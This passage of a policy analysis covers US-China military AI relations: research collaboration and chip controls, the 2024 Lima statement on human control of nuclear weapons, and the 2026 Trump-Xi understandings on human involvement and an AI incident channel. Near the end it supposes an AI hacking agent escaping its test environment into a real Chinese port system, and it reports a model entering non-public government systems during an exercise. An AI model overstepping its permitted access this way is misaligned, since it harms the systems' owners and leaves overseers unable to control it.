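A joint paper is usually public, so the PLA can read it without having helped write it. But co-authors also learn which approaches failed, how to clean the data and how to make the code run. Someone who spends a year in a foreign laboratory learns this about many projects and can teach it to colleagues back home.

Corporate laboratories work in a similar way. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory had published three papers the previous year with academics from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Researchers also change employers. Sun Jian, a leading researcher at the laboratory, left in 2016 to become chief scientist of Megvii, a Chinese face-recognition company that the US government later blacklisted over surveillance in Xinjiang. Critics of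 Google's Beijing center had this kind of indirect route in mind, although none of these facts shows that a particular weapon or military program benefited.

ASPI's approach works better for scientists who belong to the PLA than for civilian universities that occasionally work for the PLA. McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the research institutions and nontraditional vendors in their purchasing data were not under American sanctions. Washington handled the same problem with chips by restricting products above a technical threshold, but no simple measure separates dangerous research projects from harmless ones. A government must either judge projects individually, which is slow, or ban whole institutions and fields.

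### Congress and the narrowed science agreement

Congress has concentrated on Pentagon-funded research. *CCP on the Quad* (2024), a report by the House committees on China and education, identified almost 9,000 papers from the previous decade that had funding from the Pentagon or intelligence agencies and co-authors at Chinese institutions. More than 2,000 of the Pentagon-funded papers had co-authors in China's defense research and industrial base. A follow-up by the China committee, *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), found about 1,400 Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese partners over a two-year period, more than half of them with organizations linked to that base.

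These figures are good evidence that the Pentagon paid little attention to who worked on its projects, but weaker evidence that the projects passed know-how to China's military. They count papers in many fields, and most of those papers report basic research that anyone can read. The case for restriction is strongest where an American laboratory gave a military partner skills or unpublished results that the partner could not have obtained from journals.

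Congress has been more willing to limit funding than to forbid collaboration. The December 2024 defense law restricted Pentagon money for fundamental research done with certain listed institutions, but allowed waivers. In 2025 the House approved the SAFE Research Act as part of its annual defense bill. The act would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had recently worked with institutions tied to China and other adversaries, even on an ordinary joint paper. University groups objected, and negotiators left it out of the final law. Chip legislation was also moving slowly, and in April 2026 McFaul and Bresnick counted dozens of proposals that Congress had not passed.

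The two governments narrowed their scientific cooperation at about the same time. Their science and technology agreement, signed in 1979 just after they established diplomatic relations, lapsed in August 2024. On December 13 they signed a five-year extension that covers only basic research and leaves out critical and emerging technologies. It adds protections for researchers' safety and rules on sharing data fairly.

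The United States considers AI a critical technology, so the agreement no longer supports joint government work on it. The direct effect on military AI is probably small. The agreement covers cooperation between government agencies, in fields such as weather and public health, and most joint AI research is between universities and companies, which do not need the agreement. Still, the extension is a useful example of a limit that both countries accepted without ending all contact.

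### The case for keeping joint research open

Supporters of joint research reply that most of it is open and civilian, and that the United States gains as well. In 2015 Sun and three colleagues at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory invented the residual network, a design that made very deep image-recognition models practical. They published it, and engineers worldwide adopted it. American companies and the American military benefited from it as much as anyone in China.

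Talent matters even more than individual papers. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 37 percent in the United States. A policy that drove away many of the Chinese-educated researchers would slow American AI, including the commercial models the Pentagon buys, and could strengthen any Chinese laboratories they joined.

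There are signs that broad suspicion pushes researchers to leave the United States. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese ties. Xie and colleagues, in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and roughly six in ten had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, and many who think about leaving will stay. But losing even a few leading researchers would hurt the United States more than it would gain from blocking papers that the PLA can read anyway.

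Bresnick told the Wall Street Journal that Washington had to choose among options including wider sanctions on Chinese institutions and limited continued cooperation. "There's a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy," he said, in remarks that CSET republished. A narrower policy would bar PLA scientists and people who hide their affiliations. It would also keep sensitive projects closed but leave most basic research alone. This policy would miss some transfers through civilian universities, but a ban broad enough to catch them would also end much harmless work.

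### What denial can restrain, and its effect on agreements

Chip controls are the most likely of these policies to slow Chinese AI, and they most directly hinder the training of large models. The remote-access rule could strengthen them by closing a route that leading Chinese companies used openly. Neither policy can do much to limit small models for drones or open-weight models that the PLA already has. Limits on joint research can keep some skills and unpublished results from military scientists, but not knowledge that has already been published.

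A US-China agreement to keep a human in charge of certain weapons would cover cheap models on drones, which export controls miss, as well as frontier models in command centers. It would also bind the American military, which export controls do not slow down. But wherever inspectors could not check the software, each country would have to rely on the other's word. The claim that denying China technology is more reliable than an agreement therefore seems right for frontier training, but doubtful for much of the AI that armed forces use in combat.

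The United States and China have reached agreements despite the controls. Biden and Xi made their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons two years after the first chip rules, and Trump and Xi reached their understanding on human involvement in military AI in the same month as the remote-access rule. But the controls have also provoked retaliation. On June 22, 2026, after the Pentagon expanded its list of Chinese military companies, China's finance ministry barred government purchases of products made by 46 American entities (Arnold & Porter, *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies*, 2026). They included Lockheed Martin and Shield AI, which makes autonomous military aircraft. These companies had little prospect of selling to the Chinese government, so the ban was probably more a signal than a serious economic blow.

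Controls could make a more ambitious agreement harder by encouraging secrecy. An agreement to limit large training runs would need both countries to disclose where their big computers are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that Chinese announcements of new supercomputers often led to American sanctions, which may have made owners disclose less, especially if they used smuggled chips. If Chinese chips replaced American ones, inspectors also could not rely on monitoring features built into Nvidia's products, and would need China's help to build similar features into Huawei's.

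Washington could offer to relax the controls in exchange for military restraint, but the reversals of 2025 and 2026 have made such an offer less valuable. Within 20 months, Chinese leaders have seen the United States restrict the H20, release it, open sales of the H200 and then close off overseas data centers. They would have little reason to give up a military program for chips they might lose access to under the next rule.

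## The 2024 Biden-Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons

On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first joint statement by American and Chinese leaders on a military use of AI. They made it despite the US chip controls, which the Chinese side protested at every official meeting that led to the statement. The statement rules out only one use of AI, which neither country was known to be planning.

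### American and Chinese proposals for military AI

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it promise to use military AI lawfully and to guard against accidents, bias and unintended escalation, but they are not legally bound to do so. The declaration had 32 endorsements by November 1, 2023 (Lieber Institute, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, 2023) and 47 a few weeks later (Vergun, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, 2023). China was not among the about 53 countries that had signed by May 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss AI risk* (2024).

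China also made proposals on military AI. China Justice Observer's *China to Regulate Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) summarizes a December 2021 position paper in which the foreign ministry urged countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. China (2022) then told the United Nations that countries should develop and use military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, deals mostly with civilian AI, but as Qi notes, it makes the same appeal to major powers. It also opposes unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain, a clear objection to American chip controls.

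In February 2026, at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, a Chinese arms control official said that China would keep equipping its forces with AI but would "refrain from engaging in an AI arms race", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. This promise is hard to test because he did not explain what would count as a race, so China could double its spending on military AI and still call it ordinary modernization.

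Qi considers the two countries' principles compatible in spirit, but each government had reasons to doubt the other's proposals. Xiao says officials first ask whether an idea would help the other side. Americans tend to see Chinese AI as part of a contest between political systems, while many in China regard American-led rules as an exclusive club meant to contain their country.

Both suspicions had some basis. The United States wrote its declaration and then invited others to sign, so China would have been signing an American text. China's appeal against seeking absolute advantage would have restricted the leading military more than the one catching up. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) also criticized the Chinese position paper for leaving Beijing free to build autonomous weapons.

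By 2026 neither the United States nor China would sign even a general declaration, though 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed one. Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, argued that Washington wanted to protect its lead and that Beijing feared rules that would lock that lead in. The newspaper is not a neutral source on American motives, but Jin also pointed out that neither country could check whether the other was complying.

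### Woodside and Geneva

At their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. Each government then published its own summary of the meeting. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) describes the talks as a way to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and improve safety. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists them among several areas of dialogue and cooperation and does not mention AI's risks. It also records Xi's complaint that American export controls and sanctions hurt China's legitimate interests.

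The talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the American officials came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent diplomats, Communist Party foreign policy officials, and staff from the agencies for science, industry, economic planning and the internet. Neither side listed anyone from its defense ministry.

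The White House wrote afterwards that it had raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". In the Chinese account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, China called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and protested against American restrictions. The protest was predictable because the Commerce Department runs the chip controls. The two sides announced no agreement.

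*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) blames a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. It also describes the meeting as focused on military AI, which neither government's account supports. Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calls the talks "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) and says the two sides arrived with different expectations. His explanation fits the record better, because China did send officials from its science and industry ministries, and the two governments had described the purpose of the talks differently since Woodside.

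At the same time, American officials were pressing China on human control of nuclear weapons. The Japan Times (2024) reported that on May 2 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitment that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. Scharre called this "a low bar to clear" in an interview for Keaten's (2024) *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*. But a US spokesperson would not confirm that the subject would be a priority in Geneva, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*.

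### The unofficial dialogue

Experts and former officials had been discussing military AI since October 2019, when Brookings and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and national security. Diplomats call such meetings "Track II" because the participants do not represent their governments, which can ignore or disown whatever they propose. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 14 rounds by June 2026.

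In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), several participants explained how the dialogue worked. In the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, said the memos weakened an argument for rushing. If Americans think that Chinese engineers don't understand the dangers, they may expect China to field unsafe systems and see little point in being careful themselves. A Chinese memo describing the same dangers makes that harder to believe, although it can't prove that the PLA will act on what Chinese experts know.

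The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote accident scenarios that did not reveal which country had caused the accident, and in some games Americans and Chinese played on the same team. In August 2024 the two institutions published a shared glossary. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said the work on terms such as "meaningful human control" was partly meant to find out why the two sides understood them differently.

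Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits the dialogue with laying the groundwork for the Lima statement. Participants had agreed that humans should stay in control of nuclear launches, so the dialogue plausibly had some influence. But Brookings has an interest in claiming that influence, and the US government had already committed to human control in 2022 and was publicly asking China to do the same. The dialogue probably mattered more in Beijing, where it gave Chinese experts time to study the idea before their government had to take a position.

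### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

The two governments did not publish a joint text in Lima. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reproduces both readouts, which differ in their passages on AI:

| Point | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes |
| More international cooperation and "AI for good" | Yes | Yes |
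| Addressing AI's risks and improving its safety | Yes | No |
| Developing military AI prudently and responsibly | Yes | No |

The Chinese-language report by Han and Yang for the state news agency Xinhua leaves out the same two points, so translation does not explain the differences. The last omission is odd. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", a phrase China had used at the United Nations in 2022. Chinese officials may have been willing to recommend prudence to the world but not to record it as an understanding with Washington.

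The sentence on nuclear weapons is almost identical in the US and Chinese readouts, and neither version mentions AI. The context makes the meaning clear, and Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) states it explicitly as "human control, instead of AI". The natural reading is that neither country will let a machine decide by itself to use a nuclear weapon.

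The statement allows either country to use AI to search radar and satellite data for signs of an attack, or to suggest targets and draft plans for a nuclear strike. It does not cover conventional weapons, even autonomous ones that could destroy the other side's nuclear forces. The readouts do not define human control, so a leader who approved a computer's recommendation within a minute would presumably satisfy them. They also do not provide for inspections, data exchanges or other means of verification.

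In 2022, the United States, Britain and France made a broader commitment to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Because warning systems and intelligence reports inform such decisions, that wording covers much of what the Lima statement leaves out, though it does not mention AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), the first draft of the American political declaration contained similar language, but the final version did not mention nuclear weapons.

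### How AI could shape a nuclear decision

Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, American software searches satellite images for Chinese mobile missiles being prepared for launch. China prepares a launch on one day in 1,000. The software always detects the preparations, but it also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other days. Over 1,000 days it would raise one true alarm and about ten false ones, so each alarm would have about a 9 percent chance of being right. The real odds would be higher in a crisis, but nobody would know by how much.

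A language model then combines the alarm with other reports and writes that the missiles "are preparing to fire", leaving out the error rate. Officers pass the summary to the president, who has ten minutes to decide and orders a strike. The United States has kept to the Lima statement because a human made the decision, but the president may have believed that an attack was almost certain when it was unlikely.

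Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, worries about this kind of indirect influence. People tend to trust machines too much when they are short of time, and leaders may not know that AI shaped a report they are reading. He would require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Disclosure would help the president in the example only if it included the software's error rate.

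The AI in such a chain could easily come from civilian companies. Shanahan names both Project Maven's computer vision and large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* describes tests of how general-purpose models respond to simulated crises. Alibaba's Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45 percent of the time. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10 percent of cases.

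CSIS emphasizes the Chinese models, but Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro were about as escalatory as Qwen2. Several of the models were old by the time CSIS published its article in 2026. The tests are a good reason to check a model before it advises anyone in a crisis, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen in a real crisis, when officers could question or ignore the advice.

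AI could also make nuclear war more likely without advising anyone to start one. Some PLA units asked for software to analyze sonar data, hoping it would help China find American submarines. If it did, American leaders might fear losing weapons that they count on to survive a first strike. Shanahan warns that this fear would give a country more reason to strike early. The Lima statement would not prevent China from buying the software.

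### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union addressed another shared danger in much more detail. In the 1960s, their ships and aircraft often harassed each other at close range. An American destroyer collided with two Soviet ships on consecutive days in 1967, and a Soviet bomber crashed the next year after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

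The agreement required ships to stay far enough apart to avoid collisions, though it set no fixed distance. Crews were not allowed to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Ships had to signal their maneuvers, and pilots had to take care near the other side's vessels. Each country also gave several days' notice of dangerous activities on the high seas and reported incidents through naval attachés. The two countries met every year to review how the rules were working.

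The agreement lasted until the end of the Cold War, and Russia has kept it in force since. It survived partly because it required little of either navy. Neither had to give up ships or stop following the other's fleet, and both protected their own sailors by obeying the rules. At the annual meetings, naval officers could deal with complaints as professional matters even when relations between their governments were bad. The rules did not always hold. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, where the two countries disagreed about the right of passage.

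Crews could also see violations as they happened. If a Soviet ship came too close, American sailors could photograph it and bring the evidence to the next meeting. Nobody can collect such evidence about software from a ship or a satellite. Even an inspector who read the code would not know how much weight an officer would give its advice in a crisis, and engineers could change the code after the inspector left.

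States have already agreed on norms for cyberspace that they cannot verify. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity expert in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, said that governments tend to accuse each other of breaking these norms because they lack the technical means to check compliance.

Other countries can observe how some AI systems behave. For example, the United States and China could agree on how closely an uncrewed boat may approach a warship, and the warship's crew could check the distance without knowing anything about the boat's software. If the boat came too close, the crew could not tell whether someone had ordered the approach or the software had failed, so the two navies would need a quick way to ask each other.

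China may find even such rules less attractive than the Soviet Union did. Chinese officials have objected that safety rules for encounters near their coast make it easier for American forces to keep operating there. The Soviet navy sailed close to American ships in many parts of the world and had more to gain from rules that applied equally to both sides.

### What the statement changed

The Lima statement seems to have recorded a choice both countries had already made. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, the Biden administration had adopted a prohibition in a national security memo the month before. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. Ten months later, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly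 into its formal launch decisions.

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement but not the policy. In their view, each government thought human control was a good idea whatever the other did. If this is right, the statement was not much of a costly signal, because neither side gave anything up to make it.

China's public position did change. After the Lima meeting, a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a document with a similar principle at a summit in Seoul. Sullivan did not explain what had changed, but pointed out that the two countries had not reached this agreement at Woodside. A Chinese leader who later wanted to automate nuclear launches would have to contradict Xi's words. This is a small obstacle, but it could matter if AI improved enough to make automation tempting.

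There is no sign that either military slowed its adoption of AI. In March 2025 the commander of American nuclear forces told senators that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to humans, a plan consistent with the Lima statement.

Civilian technology also continued to move into military use. OpenAI and Anduril announced work on drone defense 18 days after the Lima meeting, and by March 2025 a PLA unit was asking for a cyber training range that worked with DeepSeek. Neither project involved a decision to use nuclear weapons, so the statement gave the companies and military units no reason to change their plans. It is therefore a poor test of whether an agreement can slow military adoption of civilian technology.

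Reporters asked Sullivan whether the incoming Trump administration would carry out the statement, and he replied that he had received no assurances. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS.

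## The 2026 Trump-Xi understandings on AI incidents and human involvement

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold government talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. After Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. China does not appear to have confirmed this publicly, and there seems to be no written text. If Bessent is right, the agreement goes further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons.

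### From Beijing to Washington

In Beijing, Trump and Xi set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment and agreed to start the new dialogue on AI.

Economic officials then took over the subject. On September 20, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. He excluded chip export controls from the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Four days later, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during that round of trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

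Leaving chips out probably helped, since China had protested American restrictions at the unsuccessful Geneva talks in 2024. The drawback of using trade officials is that they don't command the ships, drones or cyber units that an AI incident could involve.

### What each government announced in September

Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House then published a fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) summarizes the Chinese release. The two accounts of AI are close:

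| Point | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |

The White House said the two countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese statements kept "AI". Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, so he seems to mean the same thing by both. But researchers often use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, and an official who did not want to report an accident could claim that the American wording covered only the most advanced models. That reading might exclude an AI incident in which a cheap drone running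 on a small vision model strays into foreign airspace.

The Chinese release also said the two militaries had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Officials had discussed better military channels before the visit, according to The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes the announcement of the memorandum to China's Foreign Ministry and describes the ministry's one-page statement as light on details.

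Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). During the visit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Critics of race framing worry about this kind of reasoning, but Trump still agreed to the channel, which places no limit on what American companies or the Pentagon can build.

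### Whether the talks met in November

The militaries met first, at the annual meeting of their crisis communications working group in Washington on November 2 and 3. Cynthia Carras of the Pentagon and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA led the meeting. The two sides discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). China's defense ministry said the meeting was about carrying out what the two presidents had agreed and avoiding miscalculation (Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026)). Neither side mentioned AI in these accounts.

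The memorandum was still unsigned in mid-November. Disagreements within the US administration had slowed progress, according to *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post story. The two sides were trying to finish before the Shenzhen meeting, but Xinhua's account of it does not mention a signing.

It is less clear what happened to the AI dialogue. Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments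 had not announced a separate date and China's public summary did not list the topics Bessent had named.

By early December neither government seems to have announced that a separate round took place. Officials may have met privately, or they may have counted the Shenzhen summit as the November round, which is how The Korea Times had interpreted the White House fact sheet. In that case, the presidents, who also had tariffs and Taiwan to discuss, would have had little time to compare methods for testing AI models.

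### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC about an agreement on military AI, which he called one of the major achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him describing it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
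- "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version is by far the broadest, because "any military decisions" could include which truck gets a spare part or which satellite picture an analyst sees first. A literal reading would rule out much ordinary automation, which is a good reason to doubt that either president intended it.

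The other two versions apply only to "major" actions, a word Bessent did not define. An invasion is major, but sinking a patrol boat with a single drone may not be, even though it could start a war. The third version is the narrowest because it concerns only the launch. A general could send a thousand drones into an area and let them choose their own targets for a week, and a human would still have been involved in launching the operation.

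"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used for nuclear weapons. A person is involved if they write a drone's rules of engagement months before a battle or read a report after it. To control a system, someone would at least have to understand what it is about to do and have time to stop it. An officer who approves 100 targets an hour has 36 seconds for each, and is involved but may be doing little more than agreeing with the software.

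Bessent's phrase "decisions that SI makes" also implies that the AI makes the decision and a person takes part in it. Most advocates of human control want a person to make the decision, with the AI taking part. With no published text, Bessent's words are the best evidence of what the two presidents agreed, but he was speaking in a television interview, so it would be unfair to read them as legal drafting.

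### What China has confirmed

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) gives a different account of the AI discussion. Xi said that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". His wording is stronger than Bessent's because it refers to control, and it covers all AI. But Xinhua reports this only as something Xi called for, and doesn't mention military decisions or an agreement about them. Xinhua was willing to report agreements, since the same account says the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability".

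Xi had said much the same in September. He may have repeated his usual line, Trump may have agreed, and Bessent may then have presented the exchange as an agreement about war. Alternatively, the two leaders may have discussed military decisions in detail, and Beijing may have preferred not to publicize a limit on the PLA. China's readout of the 2024 Lima meeting omitted a passage on prudence in military AI that the White House included in its own.

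The Lima statement was narrower than the Shenzhen understanding but better documented, since both governments published almost the same sentence about nuclear weapons. If either government accused the other of breaking the Shenzhen understanding, they would first have to agree on what it was. Udinmwen (2026) noted on November 28, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

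### How it compares with existing American and Chinese policy

The Pentagon already has rules for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires the military to design them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

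The appropriate level of human involvement depends on the weapon and the situation. A human doesn't have to approve each shot, but the military must test the system under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt from this review, such as crew-supervised defenses that shoot down incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

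Four examples show how much depends on which of Bessent's phrases counts:

| Example | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's defenses fire at incoming missiles while the crew watches | Allowed if watching counts as involvement | Probably not covered | Allowed without senior review |
| A drone finds and attacks a truck by itself | Unclear, since a human sent the drone | Probably not covered | Usually needs senior review |
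| AI recommends a target and an officer approves it in ten seconds | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed without senior review |
| An AI agent breaks into an enemy's power grid by itself | A human would have to be involved | Probably covered | Not covered, because the directive excludes cyber tools |

For most weapons, the directive is more demanding than the Shenzhen understanding because it requires tests and names the officials who must approve a system. The understanding could add to the directive in cyber operations, which the directive does not cover.

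It might also make the directive harder to abandon. A defense secretary can rewrite the directive because it is Pentagon policy, though a 2023 law requires him to tell Congress within 30 days. The board that Hegseth created in January 2026 can waive requirements not set by statute, which would appear to include the directive's reviews. An official who wanted to weaken those reviews would now have to consider whether that contradicted what Trump had told Xi. This is a small obstacle, because Bessent's wording would permit almost anything the directive permits.

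China has published no rulebook as detailed as Directive 3000.09. It has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The unacceptable kind is lethal, has no human control at any point in its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can evolve beyond human expectations by learning.

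Hardly any army would want a weapon with all these features. A drone that chooses its own targets but obeys a recall order would not have all of them, so China could ban the unacceptable kind and still build most of the autonomous weapons that worry other countries. PLA officials also say that AI cannot replace commanders, which is compatible with all three of Bessent's versions. It is not clear that either military would have to cancel a program to comply with the understanding.

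Bessent's principle also resembles one of the limits Anthropic wanted to keep in its Pentagon contract, a ban on lethal autonomous warfare. The administration had excluded the company from military work for insisting on its limits. The two positions may be consistent, because the Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the rules, and in Shenzhen the president set them himself. However, the Shenzhen understanding is apparently unwritten, unlike Anthropic's contract.

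### What an incident channel could do

The channel for AI incidents has a more practical purpose. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in software. The agent is meant to attack only a copy of a port's computer system, but it gets onto the internet and enters the system of a real Chinese port that the PLA Navy also uses. The channel might help in such a case. In a similar case, EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026.

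Chinese defenders notice the intrusion during a tense week over Taiwan. They can trace it to an American data center but can't tell whether anyone ordered it. They could just cut the connection, or they could conclude that the United States is preparing for war, put forces on alert and hack into American ports in return.

Suppose that of 100 such intrusions, 20 are deliberate attacks and 80 are accidents. The American government learns of 48 of the accidents in time and warns China about them. It also uses the channel to disguise 4 of the 20 attacks as accidents. China then receives 52 warnings, 4 of which are false. A warning therefore lowers the chance that an intrusion is an attack from 20 percent to about 8 percent.

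A warning is also more credible if the Americans include the addresses the agent is using, the passwords it has stolen and instructions for removing it, so that China can shut it out. An attacker would rarely give this away because it would lose the access it had gained. If only 1 attack in 50 came with such a warning, receiving one would lower the chance that the intrusion was an attack to below 1 percent. Patell and Guest would call this a costly signal, and it works even if Chinese officials don't trust the Americans.

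A channel could also make an unreported accident look more hostile. In the first version of the example, 48 intrusions come without a warning and 16 of them are attacks, so the chance that an intrusion without a warning is an attack is 33 percent. Without a channel, the defenders would have assumed 20 percent. The two governments therefore need to make reporting reliable and tell each other honestly what they may fail to notice.

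### What the channel would need

In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what notice each side would give. EconoTimes found the same gaps in November. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for reporting an incident and a common understanding of how to respond. Without these, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

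The definition of an AI incident should depend on what the AI did and where, because a model's size is a poor guide to the danger. The governments might agree to report any AI system that enters the other country's government, military or infrastructure networks without permission, and any uncrewed vehicle that crosses an agreed boundary because its software failed. They would not have to call each other about ordinary chatbot errors.

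The company would also have to tell its own government quickly. If its lawyers took two days to approve a report after its engineers discovered the escaped agent, the channel would be useless when it was needed. A workable rule might require the company to report within an hour and its government to send a first warning within another hour, with technical details to follow. Qi's short template would suit the first warning because officials could fill it in before they understood the cause.

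The public statements don't identify who would staff the channel. The Treasury and China's commerce ministry handled the negotiations, but neither is an obvious contact for reporting a cyber intrusion at night. The duty officers would need translators, a way to confirm that a message was genuine, and a direct line to people who could delay a military response.

China has not always responded when the United States sought contact. Its leaders have tended to treat contact as a favor they can withdraw, which is least helpful in a crisis. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft in April 2001, the US ambassador in Beijing spent hours trying to reach officials who would talk to him. In August 2022, China suspended several military talks to protest US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, it refused a Pentagon request for a call between the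 defense chiefs just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

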